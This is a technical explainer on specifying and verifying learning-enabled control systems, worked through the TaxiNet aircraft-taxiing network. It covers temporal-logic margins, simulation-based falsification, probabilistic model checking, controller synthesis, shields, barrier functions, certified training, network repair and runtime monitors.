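Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for properties of quantities that vary over time. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as abs(cte) ≤ 5, and its temporal operators can have time limits. For a given trajectory, each formula has a numerical margin that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. Researchers call this margin "robustness", but it has little to do with the robustness of a network.

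| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| abs(cte) ≤ *c*, at time *t* | *c* − abs(cte(*t*)) |
| G φ (always φ) | The smallest margin of φ at any time in the interval |
| F φ (eventually φ) | The largest margin of φ at any time in the interval |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two margins |
| not φ | The margin of φ with its sign reversed |

If the limit is 5 metres and an aircraft's offset at four successive times is 1.0, 2.6, 4.2 and 3.1 metres, the margins are 4.0, 2.4, 0.8 and 1.9 metres. The margin for an "always" property is the smallest of these, so the run's margin is 0.8 metres. If the largest offset were 5.6 metres, the run's margin would be −0.6 metres.

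A combined formula is useful when the aircraft starts away from the line:

F[0,10] G (abs(cte) ≤ 1.5)

The aircraft's offset must fall to 1.5 metres or less at some point in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the run. Suppose the offsets at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds are 6.0, 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 metres. From 10 seconds onwards the largest offset is 1.2 metres, which gives a margin of 0.3 metres. Any earlier starting point gives a negative margin. The "eventually" operator takes the largest margin across the starting points, so the run passes by 0.3 metres.

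If a formula limits the offset to 8 metres and the heading to 35 degrees, taking the smaller of the two margins compares metres with degrees. Dividing each margin by its own limit first avoids this. The simulator also records the state only at intervals, so it can miss a larger offset between samples. At 5 metres per second and a heading of at most 35 degrees, the offset changes by less than 2.9 metres per second. Between samples 0.1 seconds apart, it can therefore exceed both recorded values by at most about 0.15 metres. A recorded margin of 0.8 metres is enough to rule out the offset passing its limit between samples, but 0.1 metres is not.

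### Searching for failures

Falsification is a search for a simulated run that violates the property. The tester chooses which conditions can vary, such as the time of day and the starting position, and an algorithm searches for values that make the margin negative. The made-up example below uses the 5-metre limit.

| Run | Time of day | Starting offset | Largest offset | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
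| 1 | 12:00 | 1 m | 1.9 m | 3.1 m |
| 2 | 14:00 | 1 m | 3.4 m | 1.6 m |
| 3 | 15:00 | 1 m | 4.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 4 | 15:00 | 2 m | 4.9 m | 0.1 m |
| 5 | 15:20 | 2 m | 5.6 m | −0.6 m |

The first four runs all pass, so a tester who recorded only "pass" or "fail" would have no reason to prefer afternoons. The falling margin shows which way to search. Algorithms differ in how they use the margin. Cross-entropy sampling, for example, draws a batch of runs, keeps those with the lowest margins, and shifts the sampling distribution towards them.

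A search that finds no failure proves nothing about the runs it didn't try. If failures occupy one part in 10,000 of the search space, 4,000 random runs have a 67% chance of missing all of them. A guided search may do better, but it can also get stuck. If the margin rises between the ordinary afternoon runs and a small region of failures, an algorithm that follows falling margins will move away from the failures.

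Random runs support a statistical claim if conditions occur in them about as often as in actual use. A guided search deliberately chooses unusual conditions, so it supports such a claim only after further calculation. It could support a proof only if the tester also had a proven limit on how fast the margin can change between tested points, which nobody is likely to have for a camera and a large network.

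### Properties to measure over many runs

The margin describes one run. Simulation entries in a catalogue also cover sets of runs and other measures of danger.

| Property | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | Divide the range of each parameter into intervals and count the combinations that at least one run includes | It omits parameters that nobody listed |
| Time to collision | Divide the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the gap is closing; record the lowest value in the run | It assumes that neither party turns or brakes |
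| Failure probability | Draw runs from the pattern of use and take the share that violate the property | Rare failures need very many runs |
| Behaviour at the edge of the ODD | Worsen one condition in steps, for example visibility, until the margin reaches zero; check whether the system notices and stops | The simulator may be least accurate there |

In taxiing, the counterpart of time to collision is the time until the aircraft would cross the 8-metre edge. An aircraft 4.2 metres from the line, moving at 5 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees outwards, drifts sideways at about 0.87 metres per second and would cross the edge in 4.4 seconds. Another aircraft at the same offset but pointing inwards has the same margin and is in much less danger, so the time to crossing complements the margin.

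Scenario coverage falls quickly as the number of parameters grows, as it does for [test data and the ODD](#). Twelve hours of daylight, six types of cloud, 20 stretches of runway, eight bands of starting offset and six bands of starting heading give 69,120 combinations, and 4,000 runs can cover at most 6% of them.

### The VerifAI study of TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues applied falsification to TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates tests, runs them in a simulator and computes the margins. They connected it to the flight simulator X-Plane and wrote the properties in metric temporal logic, which is closely related to STL. Boeing supplied the network without describing its training images, so the Berkeley members of the team didn't know what those images left out.

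Each test simulated 30 seconds of taxiing. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline, up to 30 degrees off its direction and anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway. The time of day ranged from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and the clouds and rain varied. Because many runs started outside the 1.5-metre limit, the team used the combined formula above, which allows 10 seconds to reach the line.

Random sampling was enough to find failures. Of more than 4,000 runs, only 55.2% satisfied the property, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. These rates do not estimate how often TaxiNet would fail in service, where an aircraft would rarely start 8 metres off the centreline at a 30-degree angle.

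The team then plotted the margin against each parameter and found three patterns:

- The network did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim.
- Between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, the aircraft veered off completely, with margins around −30 metres. Another runway crosses there and hides the markings.
- On cloudless afternoons the results fluctuated strongly, although the images were bright and clear.

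The images suggested an explanation for the afternoon fluctuations. Shortly after noon, the aircraft's own shadow enters the image and moves across it. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. When the team repeated the cloudless runs with shadows switched off in X-Plane, the fluctuations disappeared. In another experiment, they gave the controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The controller then satisfied the property in every case that had failed, so the network's estimates had caused the failures. Both experiments would be hard to do with a real aircraft.

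Retraining helped, as the table shows. Each new network learned from a training set of the same size as the original.

| Network | Runs satisfying the property | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random X-Plane scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

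The last network did better at the crossing but still typically strayed several metres there. On the rest of the runway, it did worse than the other two retrained networks. If each row represents about 4,000 runs, the difference between 0.6% and 0.5% is within sampling error. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate far too high for a safety-critical system, and describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

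Adding failures to the training data can also make a network perform worse. The team continued training the network that had an 82% success rate, using 20% more images. General images raised the success rate to 85%. Images from a distribution that cross-entropy sampling had concentrated on failures left it at 82%, and images of the crossing lowered it to 73%.

### Replacing the network with a table of errors

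Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities, so they don't need to simulate images. The closed loop is then small enough for the model checker PRISM to analyse exhaustively, whereas simulating thousands of runs is slow and never covers every possible run.

They first divide the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three: left, straight (within about 11.7 degrees of the line) and right. Then they run the network on 11,108 labelled images and count how often it confuses one band with another. Dividing each count by the total for the true band gives the probabilities. For the heading they are:

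| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

A similar table covers the position. The size of these tables depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network, so the method works for a network of any size. Simple rules describe the controller and the aircraft. For example, if the aircraft is straight and central and the controller orders a right turn, the aircraft moves one band to the right and its heading changes to "right". PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the line) or turns by more than 35 degrees.

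The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight. The controller commands a right turn with a probability of 0.266, mostly because the network estimates "left" instead of "straight". That turn leaves the aircraft to the right of the line, pointing right. A second right turn would take it past 35 degrees, and the controller commands one with a probability of 0.037, mainly when the network places the aircraft on the line and again estimates "left". The chance of both turns is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. The aircraft can still recover after the first wrong turn, and the next command straightens it in 76% of cases.

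Leaving the taxiway takes at least three moves, and the same tables give it a probability of about 0.9%, which already exceeds the 0.1% limit in the [formalised taxiing requirement](#). However, a single turn in this model moves the aircraft by a whole 3.2-metre position band, so the figure reflects the coarseness of the model more than the behaviour of a real aircraft.

The team also added a run-time guard. From the network's internal values on 5,554 other images, they extracted rules that identify inputs on which the network tends to be wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image matches a rule, the system rejects it and takes another, aborting after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images. On the rest, the share of correct heading bands rose from 70% to 76%, and the probability of the double right turn fell from about 1% to 0.4%.

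The model probably makes the guard look better than it is. It gives every new picture an independent 82% chance of passing, so ten failures in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But if a shadow or fog caused the first rejection, the next picture will probably show the same shadow or fog. The aircraft would then abort much more often than the model predicts.

The error table has the same weakness. Using it requires assuming that, for a given true position and heading, each estimate is independent of the last. A network that gets the heading wrong because of the light will probably get it wrong again a moment later, and consecutive errors are what take the aircraft off the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the images represent a fixed pattern of use. A 30-step analysis took less than 0.1 seconds, but its results are only as reliable as these assumptions.

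### Separate tables for separate conditions

Using a separate table for each condition helps address this problem. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading band correctly for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones.

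They then analysed 40 steps of taxiing as two scenarios of 20 steps each. In the table, a "nominal" start means the aircraft is central and straight with probability at least 0.9, and a "right" start means it is at the far right with at least that probability. Each figure is the worst case over all starts that fit the description.

| Light in the two scenarios | Error probability, nominal start | Error probability, right start |
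|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| One table for all images | 0.307 | 0.399 |

The single table gives 0.307, which is ten times the figure for a bright taxi run and just over half the figure for a dark one. An operator who saw only that number might reject the system entirely, even though restricting it to bright conditions would remove most of the risk.

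The method is efficient because each scenario needs only one analysis. Its summary lists, for every starting state, the probability of an error during the scenario and the probabilities of the states in which it can end. Watson and colleagues illustrate this with two states. From state 1, a scenario fails with probability 0.2, ends in state 1 with 0.6 and ends in state 2 with 0.2. From state 2 it fails with probability 0.1. If the scenario happens twice, starting from state 1, the total error probability is

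0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

The same arithmetic applies to any sequence of scenarios known in advance. An unknown sequence needs a more general rule. If each scenario has an error probability of at most ε from any starting condition in a given set, and always returns the aircraft to that set, then *k* scenarios in any order have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)*ᵏ*. For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the team proved this with ε = 0.306. The bound is then 52% for two scenarios and 97% for ten, which is valid but of little practical use. For bright scenarios alone, ε can be 0.01, and the bound for ten scenarios is just under 10%.

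Watson and colleagues advise taking the absolute probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are simplified. The comparison between light and dark is more trustworthy. Within each condition, the estimates are still independent from step to step, and someone has to know which conditions to separate. A split into bright and dark would not isolate the shadow that caused problems for the network in X-Plane.

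### Allowing for uncertainty in the table

Each probability in the table is also only an estimate. The network placed the aircraft on the right in none of the 398 images from the far left of the taxiway, so that entry in the table is zero. If the images are independent, the true probability could still be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence.

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but could analyse at most four steps within two hours. They also had to leave out transitions that never occurred in the data, although this hardly changed the interval in the one case they could compare. When the aircraft was on the line, the network placed it to the right in 604 images and to the left in 40, but their printed code for the system without a guard swaps these counts. If the published intervals come from that code, they need recalculating.

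The unified method of Peper and colleagues includes this uncertainty in the table. The zero above would become a range such as 0 to 0.75%, and the model checker would use the least favourable value in that range. Their check on new environments also addresses the fixed pattern of use that the earlier analysis assumed but did not check. The team tested the method on a synthetic steering task and a simulated car on a hill, so its value for an aircraft is still unknown.

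### Fidelity of the simulator

Every simulation result depends on the simulator's fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the real system in the respects that matter. Which respects matter depends on the component being tested, so fidelity is itself a property that needs a definition and evidence. For example, X-Plane might reproduce an aircraft's steering accurately enough but not its shadow.

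Engineers can check it at three levels. For images, they can photograph the runway from surveyed positions, render the same scenes and compare the network's estimates:

abs(*f*(*x*_real) − *f*(*x*_simulated)) ≤ δ

for a stated share of the pairs. Asking people whether the pictures look realistic is no substitute, because a network may react to textures that people ignore. For motion, engineers can give the real and simulated aircraft the same steering commands and compare the paths. For outcomes, they can repeat simulated scenarios in reality and compare the verdicts.

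In the TaxiNet studies, Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw rain only when its rain setting reached about 25%, so they excluded lower settings, and their results don't cover light rain. The bright and dark tables show how much lighting can matter too. A simulator that made dark scenes look bright could give an error probability of 0.030 instead of 0.551.

There is less evidence on whether simulation results hold in the real world. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) takes scenario tests of self-driving cars from simulation to the real world, using test equipment that includes an articulated pedestrian dummy. The TaxiNet studies do not compare simulated and real-world results, so they do not estimate how many simulated failures would recur on a real runway.

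A comparison of this kind should report how many simulated failures recur on the real system and how many simulated passes fail there. Suppose engineers repeat 40 taxiing scenarios with a real aircraft and a safety pilot. Of the 20 that failed in simulation, 12 fail again, and of the 20 that passed, one fails. The eight false alarms waste time, but the one missed failure is more serious. If 5% of all passes are wrong, then about 170 of the passes after retraining (86% of 4,000 runs) are wrong. The 5% is a weak estimate, since the true share could be anywhere between about 0.1% and 25%.

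Causes of failure found in simulation are easier to confirm than failure rates. The aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs, but that figure depends on X-Plane and on the chosen starting positions. A few real photographs from a sunny afternoon could test whether the aircraft's shadow confuses the network.

### The advantages claimed in the ISO/IEC draft

The draft of ISO/IEC 42119-3 recommends simulation for systems that combine AI with machinery and lists seven advantages of simulation. The TaxiNet results support some of these advantages better than others.

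| Claimed advantage | Evidence from TaxiNet |
|---|---|
| Safety: early tests endanger nobody | Supported. The original network left the runway in more than 360 simulated runs without damaging an aircraft |
| Efficiency: developers get rapid feedback | Supported. 4,000 runs represent 33 hours of taxiing, and the team repeated the exercise for retrained networks |
| Coverage: testers can exercise edge cases | Partly supported. The tests revealed the crossing and the shadow, but not conditions that X-Plane couldn't draw or nobody varied |
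| Adaptability: changing the environment guards against overfitting to one setting | Doubtful. The retrained networks learned from X-Plane images and took their tests in X-Plane too |
| Unbiasedness: a flexible environment can reduce bias in the results | Weak. The success rate depends on the conditions that the tester chooses |
| Prioritised failures: testers can concentrate on adverse conditions | Supported for finding failures. After about 1,200 runs, cross-entropy sampling placed 95% of its starting points between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, around the crossing |
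| Black-box use: tests need no access to the inside of the component | Supported. The team found the failures without knowing the training data |

The claims about safety and efficiency hold even if the simulator is mediocre, since a crash in X-Plane is harmless. The claims about adaptability and unbiasedness depend on how closely the simulator matches reality. Even if a developer tests many weather conditions in X-Plane, the network may still have adapted to the way X-Plane draws a runway.

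Concentrating on failures also biases the estimated failure rate unless the tester corrects for it. In one of the retraining scenarios, 50% of the starting points lay between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, compared with 20% in the original scenario. To estimate the original scenario's failure rate from that distribution, a tester would need to count each failure from a starting point in this range as 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 of a failure. Each failure from a starting point between 400 and 1,200 metres, where the share of starting points fell from 40% to 10%, would count as four.

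The draft also states that simulation replicates real-world scenarios and so can be used to assess reliability before deployment. Assessing reliability requires runs that follow the real pattern of use and a measurement of how often the simulation agrees with reality, and the VerifAI study has neither. The 0.5% for the best retrained network is therefore not a reliability figure, though the study's results are good evidence that the original network was unfit for use.

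## Properties used to synthesise controllers and programs

In the X-Plane study, engineers trained a network and then checked the property. In synthesis, an engineer first supplies a property and a model of the environment. An algorithm then either constructs a controller that satisfies the property in that model or finds that no such controller exists.

Because the property is now the input, mistakes in it have different consequences. It may be unrealisable, meaning that no controller can guarantee it against everything the environment might do. It may also be incomplete. If a verification plan omits a requirement, the evidence has a gap, but people still designed the component to do something useful. A synthesis algorithm, however, may return any controller that satisfies the property. If the only property is "never leave the taxiway", the algorithm may return a controller that never releases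 the brakes. Agogino and colleagues' requirement that the aircraft reach the end of the runway within a set time rules out that controller.

A condition in a property can also create a loophole. Suppose the property is "whenever the camera is on, the aircraft stays on the taxiway". A controller that can turn off the camera can satisfy this property by doing so, even if the aircraft then leaves the taxiway.

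### A taxiway with five positions

A small example shows how an algorithm decides whether a controller exists. The aircraft is at one of five positions across the taxiway, from −2 to 2, with the centreline at 0. At each step the controller adds a move *u* of −1, 0 or +1, and then the wind adds a disturbance *w*:

*x* ← *x* + *u* + *w*

The property is that *x* always stays between −2 and 2. The algorithm starts with all five positions and removes those from which no single move is safe against every permitted wind:

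*S*ₖ₊₁ = {*x* ∈ *S*ₖ : some *u* gives *x* + *u* + *w* ∈ *S*ₖ for every permitted *w*}

It repeats this until the set stops changing.

| Largest disturbance | Round | Set before | Where *x* + *u* must be | Set after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0 or 1 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1, 0, 1 | Nowhere | Empty |

With a wind disturbance of up to 1, the controller can keep the aircraft safe whichever position in the set it starts from. From position 2, the controller moves the aircraft to 1, and the wind then leaves it at 0, 1 or 2. The set doesn't change, so the algorithm stops after one round.

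With a disturbance of up to 2, the aircraft has to be at 0 before the wind acts, and the controller can only get there from −1, 0 or 1. In the second round, the wind can move the aircraft to any of five positions, but only three are still in the set. The safe set is therefore empty. No controller can satisfy the property, so more training data would not help a neural network.

A wider taxiway only delays the failure, because the wind can push the aircraft a net one position outward at every step. With positions from −*n* to *n*, the controller can guarantee at most *n* − 1 steps. Stronger steering helps, because a controller that can move by 2 can return to 0 from anywhere on the taxiway. The engineers could also assume that a step without wind follows every gust. The three middle positions are then safe starting points, but the guarantee depends on the assumption, which needs evidence from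 weather data.

### Reactive synthesis and conflicting requirements

Reactive synthesis applies the same idea to properties in temporal logic. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik et al., 2025) describes it as a game in which the environment chooses values for its variables and the system responds by choosing values for its own. If the system has a strategy that wins against every sequence of environment moves, the specification is realisable and the strategy is the controller. For properties that require progress, such as reaching the end of the runway, the algorithm must also ensure that the aircraft eventually gets there as well as staying safe.

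Rodríguez and colleagues give an example of two rules that look compatible. The environment chooses an integer *x*, and the system answers with an integer *y*:

- If *x* < 2, then *y* must be greater than 1 at the next step.
- If *x* ≥ 2, then *y* must be less than *x* at the same step.

The environment plays 1 and then 2. At the second step, *y* must be greater than 1 and less than 2, but no integer lies between them. If *y* could be any real number, 1.5 would work, so the conflict depends on *y* being an integer, which a reviewer could easily miss.

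Their method finds such conflicts by searching a fixed number of steps ahead. For two steps, it asks a solver whether

∃*x*₀, *x*₁ ∀*y*₀, *y*₁: the values break at least one rule

The solver returns *x*₀ = 1 and *x*₁ = 2. This explanation is unconditional because the environment can choose both values in advance. In a conditional explanation, the environment can react to the system. On the taxiway, three gusts of +2 push an aircraft off the centreline whatever the controller does. If the wind can react to each of the controller's moves, at most two gusts are needed to do this.

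The unconditional search can miss conflicts that arise only when the environment reacts. The conditional search finds every conflict that arises within the chosen number of steps. According to Agogino and colleagues, FRET similarly identifies the smallest sets of conflicting requirements and shows example traces. It also splits a large specification into parts that it can check separately.

### Shields around a learned controller

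A synthesised controller may be safe but inefficient. Engineers can instead keep a learned controller and add a shield, which intervenes only when the controller's action could violate the safety property. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tool first computes the shield from the property and a simplified model that omits features irrelevant to safety. The shield then restricts or replaces the learned controller's actions during training or operation.

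For the taxiway with a disturbance of up to 1, the whole shield is a short table:

| Position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed moves | +1 | 0, +1 | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0 | −1 |

A pre-shield offers the controller only the allowed moves, while a post-shield lets it choose freely and replaces any forbidden move. For example, if the controller chooses 0 at position 2, the post-shield substitutes −1. When several moves are safe, the choice of replacement also affects performance. In a method by Hunt and colleagues that Newcomb and Ochoa review, the system picks a safe action at random, which preserves safety but may not be the most useful choice.

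The shielding tool also accepts a probability threshold for cases in which no action is perfectly safe. The property needs to state the period that the threshold covers, because a limit of 1% per step could permit a 63% chance of failure over 100 independent steps.

Shields can also block each other. If two vehicles meet in a narrow passage, each vehicle's shield may stop it from moving because the other vehicle might not give way. Newcomb and Ochoa describe work by Xiao and colleagues in which nearby agents' shields merge into a single shield that coordinates the agents, then split again when the agents move apart.

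### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A table of allowed moves is impractical when positions and headings are continuous. A control barrier function *h* instead gives each state a safety score, and the safe set contains the states with *h* ≥ 0. As Newcomb and Ochoa define it, every safe state must have at least one action that keeps the next state in the set. For the five-position taxiway, *h*(*x*) = 2 − |*x*| meets this condition with a disturbance of up to 1. It fails with a disturbance of up to 2, because at position 2 the wind can reduce the score from 0 to −1.

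For a real aircraft, distance from the edge is not enough. Suppose the aircraft taxis at *v* = 5 metres per second, can turn at up to 5 degrees per second, and points to the right at an angle θ. Even if it turns back as fast as possible, it drifts further right until it is parallel to the line. With ω as the turning rate in radians per second, a barrier function for an edge at 8 metres is

*h*(*p*, θ) = 8 − *p* − (*v*/ω)(1 − cos θ)

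The last term is the unavoidable drift, which is 0.87 metres at 10 degrees. An aircraft at 7.5 metres with this heading has a score of −0.37. It is still on the taxiway, but no permitted steering command can keep it there. A controller using this barrier function would have to intervene earlier.

A Lyapunov function is evidence that a system returns to a target. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls as the system moves. For TaxiNet's controller, one can try

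*V*(*p*, θ) = θ² + *kp*²

where *k* is a positive constant. For small angles, choosing *k* so that the terms containing *p*θ cancel gives a rate of change of −0.88(*v*/*L*)θ², where *L* is the wheelbase. *V* therefore never rises, and it falls whenever the aircraft isn't parallel to the line. If the aircraft is parallel but off the line, the controller turns it and *V* starts to fall again, so the aircraft returns to the centreline. This argument assumes perfect estimates.

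Staying safe and returning to the centre are different properties. On the five-position taxiway, a steady wind of +1 can hold the aircraft at position 2 forever, even though the controller always moves left. The barrier condition holds because the aircraft never leaves the taxiway, but the aircraft never returns to the centre.

Engineers can design these functions by hand or learn them from data. A learned function needs a separate proof that the condition holds in every relevant state. Tan and colleagues, whose work appears in the same review, turned a value function from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) into a candidate barrier function and then verified it.

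### Extracting a readable program

Another approach is to replace a learned policy with something small enough to verify. The developer runs the policy, records which action it takes in each state, and fits a decision tree to the records. States that the tree itself reaches should be included as well, because its mistakes can take the system to states that the original policy never visited. For the taxiway, the result might be:

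- If *x* ≥ 1, move −1.
- If *x* ≤ −1, move +1.
- Otherwise, move 0.

Verification requires three checks, one for each rule. The first rule moves the aircraft from 1 or 2 to 0 or 1, where a disturbance of 1 cannot push it off the taxiway. The second rule is its mirror image, and the third leaves the aircraft at 0.

The proof applies to the tree, not to the network it came from. Even if they agree in 99% of states, the remaining 1% could all be at the edge of the taxiway. The developer should install the tree or prove a limit on how far the two can differ. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, Zhao and colleagues took the second course. They approximated a neural controller with a polynomial so that a barrier proof for the polynomial carries over to the network. In another study in the review, Khmelnitsky and colleagues extracted a small automaton from a recurrent network and tested every apparent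 violation on the network. If the network didn't show the violation, they corrected the automaton.

Extraction suits policies with a few meaningful inputs. It is of little use for TaxiNet's camera network, because a tree that splits on individual pixels would be unreadable and probably would not work. TaxiNet's controller does not need extraction, since it is already a one-line formula.

### Training networks to satisfy a property

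Certified training builds the property into the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For each training image, the algorithm computes bounds on the network's outputs over all permitted changes to the image. It then combines the ordinary loss with the loss for the worst outputs inside these bounds:

total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × worst-case loss

A larger λ gives more weight to robustness. CROWN-IBP, a method of this kind, applies the requirement around individual images. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) instead enforces properties such as global robustness, monotonicity and individual fairness over the whole input space.

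SMiLE adds two simple models to a large network to compute, from each input, a lower and an upper limit for the network's intermediate values. The system clips the values to these limits, and a final linear step produces the output. To prove the property, a solver treats every value between the limits as possible, so it does not need to analyse the large network. For example, suppose the limits for a single input number *x* are *x* − 0.2 and *x* + 0.2, and the output equals the clipped value. Two inputs at most 0.1 apart then have outputs at most 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 apart, whatever the large network computes.

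During training, an algorithm searches for pairs of inputs that violate the property and penalises them. A final phase adjusts the simple models and the last step until the solver proves that no violating pair remains. The solver proved this for all the SMiLE models in the experiments.

The table shows results for detecting the digit zero in 1,000 handwritten digits. "Verified" means the answer was correct and the method guaranteed that no permitted change could alter it.

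| Largest pixel change | Network | Unaltered images correct | Correct under attack | Correct and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ordinary | 99.6% | 99.5% | 0% |
| 0.01 | CROWN-IBP | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | SMiLE | 98.8% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| 0.10 | Ordinary | 99.6% | 66.8% | 0% |
| 0.10 | CROWN-IBP | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.10 | SMiLE | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.6% |

CROWN-IBP lost no accuracy on this easy task, in contrast to the large losses for the small photographs in VNN-COMP. SMiLE lost almost 4 percentage points at the larger pixel change. Its verified score of 90.6% is also little better than that of a network that always answers "not zero", which is perfectly robust and would score about 90% if about a tenth of the digits are zeros. But SMiLE was much faster in use, classifying and checking the test images in 0.03 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for CROWN-IBP.

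Francobaldi and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the large network can enforce more than the property requires. Their printed conditions suggest that the solver allows even two identical inputs to have different outputs within the limits, so the range of outputs can be no wider than the permitted difference. Monotonicity permits no drop, so the range must shrink to a single value, which depends only on the simple models and not on the large network.

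Enforcement also cannot correct a badly chosen property. In eight of the nine monotonicity experiments, the function the network had to learn was not monotone, so the networks satisfied the property by being wrong where that function decreases.

### Repairing a trained network

SpecRepair changes an existing network instead of starting with a special design. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, search for counterexamples by minimising a margin, as in the falsification of simulated runs. The tool then continues training with the loss

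ordinary loss + Σᵢ μᵢ max(0, −*c*ᵢ)

where *c*ᵢ is the margin at counterexample *i*. If a violation remains after training, the tool doubles its weight μᵢ and trains again. Once the search finds no more counterexamples, a verifier either proves the property, finds a violation that the search missed, or gives no answer.

| Task | Successful repairs | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
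| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 28 of 36 | Not available | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits, one image at a time | 100 of 100 | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Handwritten digits, ten images at a time | 10 of 10 | 97.8% | 93.1% |
| Small photographs | 88 of 100 | 58.6% | 69.6% |

The ACAS Xu training data are not public, so Bauer-Marquart and colleagues used the original network's answers as the correct ones. The 99.5% measures how closely the repaired network matches the original. All 28 successes concern the same property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The tool failed on both instances with a different property and on the one that combined five properties. Repair is unlikely to have raised accuracy on the photographs by 11 points, so the two accuracy figures probably come from different measurements.

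For digits, making the network robust around one image lowered its accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and doing so around ten images lowered it by almost 5. Repairing a network around thousands of images this way could therefore lower accuracy much further, and each repair would still cover only a small neighbourhood of its image.

### Runtime monitors as a fallback

Some properties can't be ensured in advance because they depend on conditions that nobody can control or predict. A runtime monitor checks them during operation. In the design that Agogino and colleagues describe, the monitor reads signals from the system and can trigger a switch from the learned component to a simpler, already assured fallback. The table lists four of their taxiing examples and adds the information each check needs.

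| Property | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Near the right edge, the aircraft doesn't keep moving right | Position and heading, preferably from a sensor that the network doesn't use |
| The network's estimates don't fluctuate | Successive estimates |
| The system operates only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. | A clock |
| A camera obstruction doesn't last | The raw images |

The source of the information matters most for the first property. If the network's position estimate is always 4 metres too far left, a monitor that relies on that estimate will miss the danger at the right edge. The check on fluctuation will not detect this error, because the error is constant.

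A monitor also has to act early enough. R2U2, one of the monitoring tools in the NASA report, typically updates every 0.1 or 1 second, and engineers can reduce false alarms by making it wait for a fault to persist before switching to the fallback. If the delay adds up to 3 seconds, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees outwards drifts 2.6 metres in that time and another 0.87 metres while the fallback straightens it. To keep the aircraft within 8 metres of the line, the monitor must detect the problem while the aircraft is no more than about 4.5 metres away from the line.

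False alarms limit how cautious a monitor can be. If the fallback is to stop the aircraft, a monitor that stops it on every taxi run is safe but makes the system useless. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a monitor that warns when a network's internal values do not resemble those from any training image. It can produce many false alarms in real use, and its developer, Cheng, proposed a more tolerant version.

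Engineers can also synthesise the monitoring software. In Cofer and colleagues' airborne collision-avoidance system, described in the same review, a monitor evaluates the neural network's flight plan and can select a backup. They synthesised the code for this decision from a formal specification and produced a proof at each step. These proofs do not cover the choice of safety rules.

### When the model or the perception is wrong

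Critics of synthesis can object that the guarantee covers a model and not the real aircraft. The taxiway controller is provably safe for a disturbance of up to 1. If a gust of 2 arrives when the aircraft is at position 2, the controller moves it to 1 and the wind pushes it to 3, off the taxiway. The controller behaves as specified, but the model underestimates the wind. Farrell and colleagues report a similar problem with a robot for grasping space debris, where requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. Runtime monitors did detect the faults that the engineers deliberately introduced.

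The same objection applies to perception. A shield that receives the wrong position looks up the wrong row of its table. If the aircraft is at 2 and the network reports −2, the shield forces a move to the right and causes the accident it should prevent.

One reply is to include perception errors in the model. Suppose the disturbance is at most 1 and the position estimate is off by at most 1. An estimate of 1 could then mean position 0, 1 or 2, and moving left is safe from all three. The other estimates also leave a safe move, so a controller still exists. If the estimate can be off by 2, an estimate of 0 could mean either edge. The edges require moves in opposite directions, and remembering earlier estimates doesn't resolve the conflict. Synthesis thus gives the perception developers a maximum tolerable error of one position.

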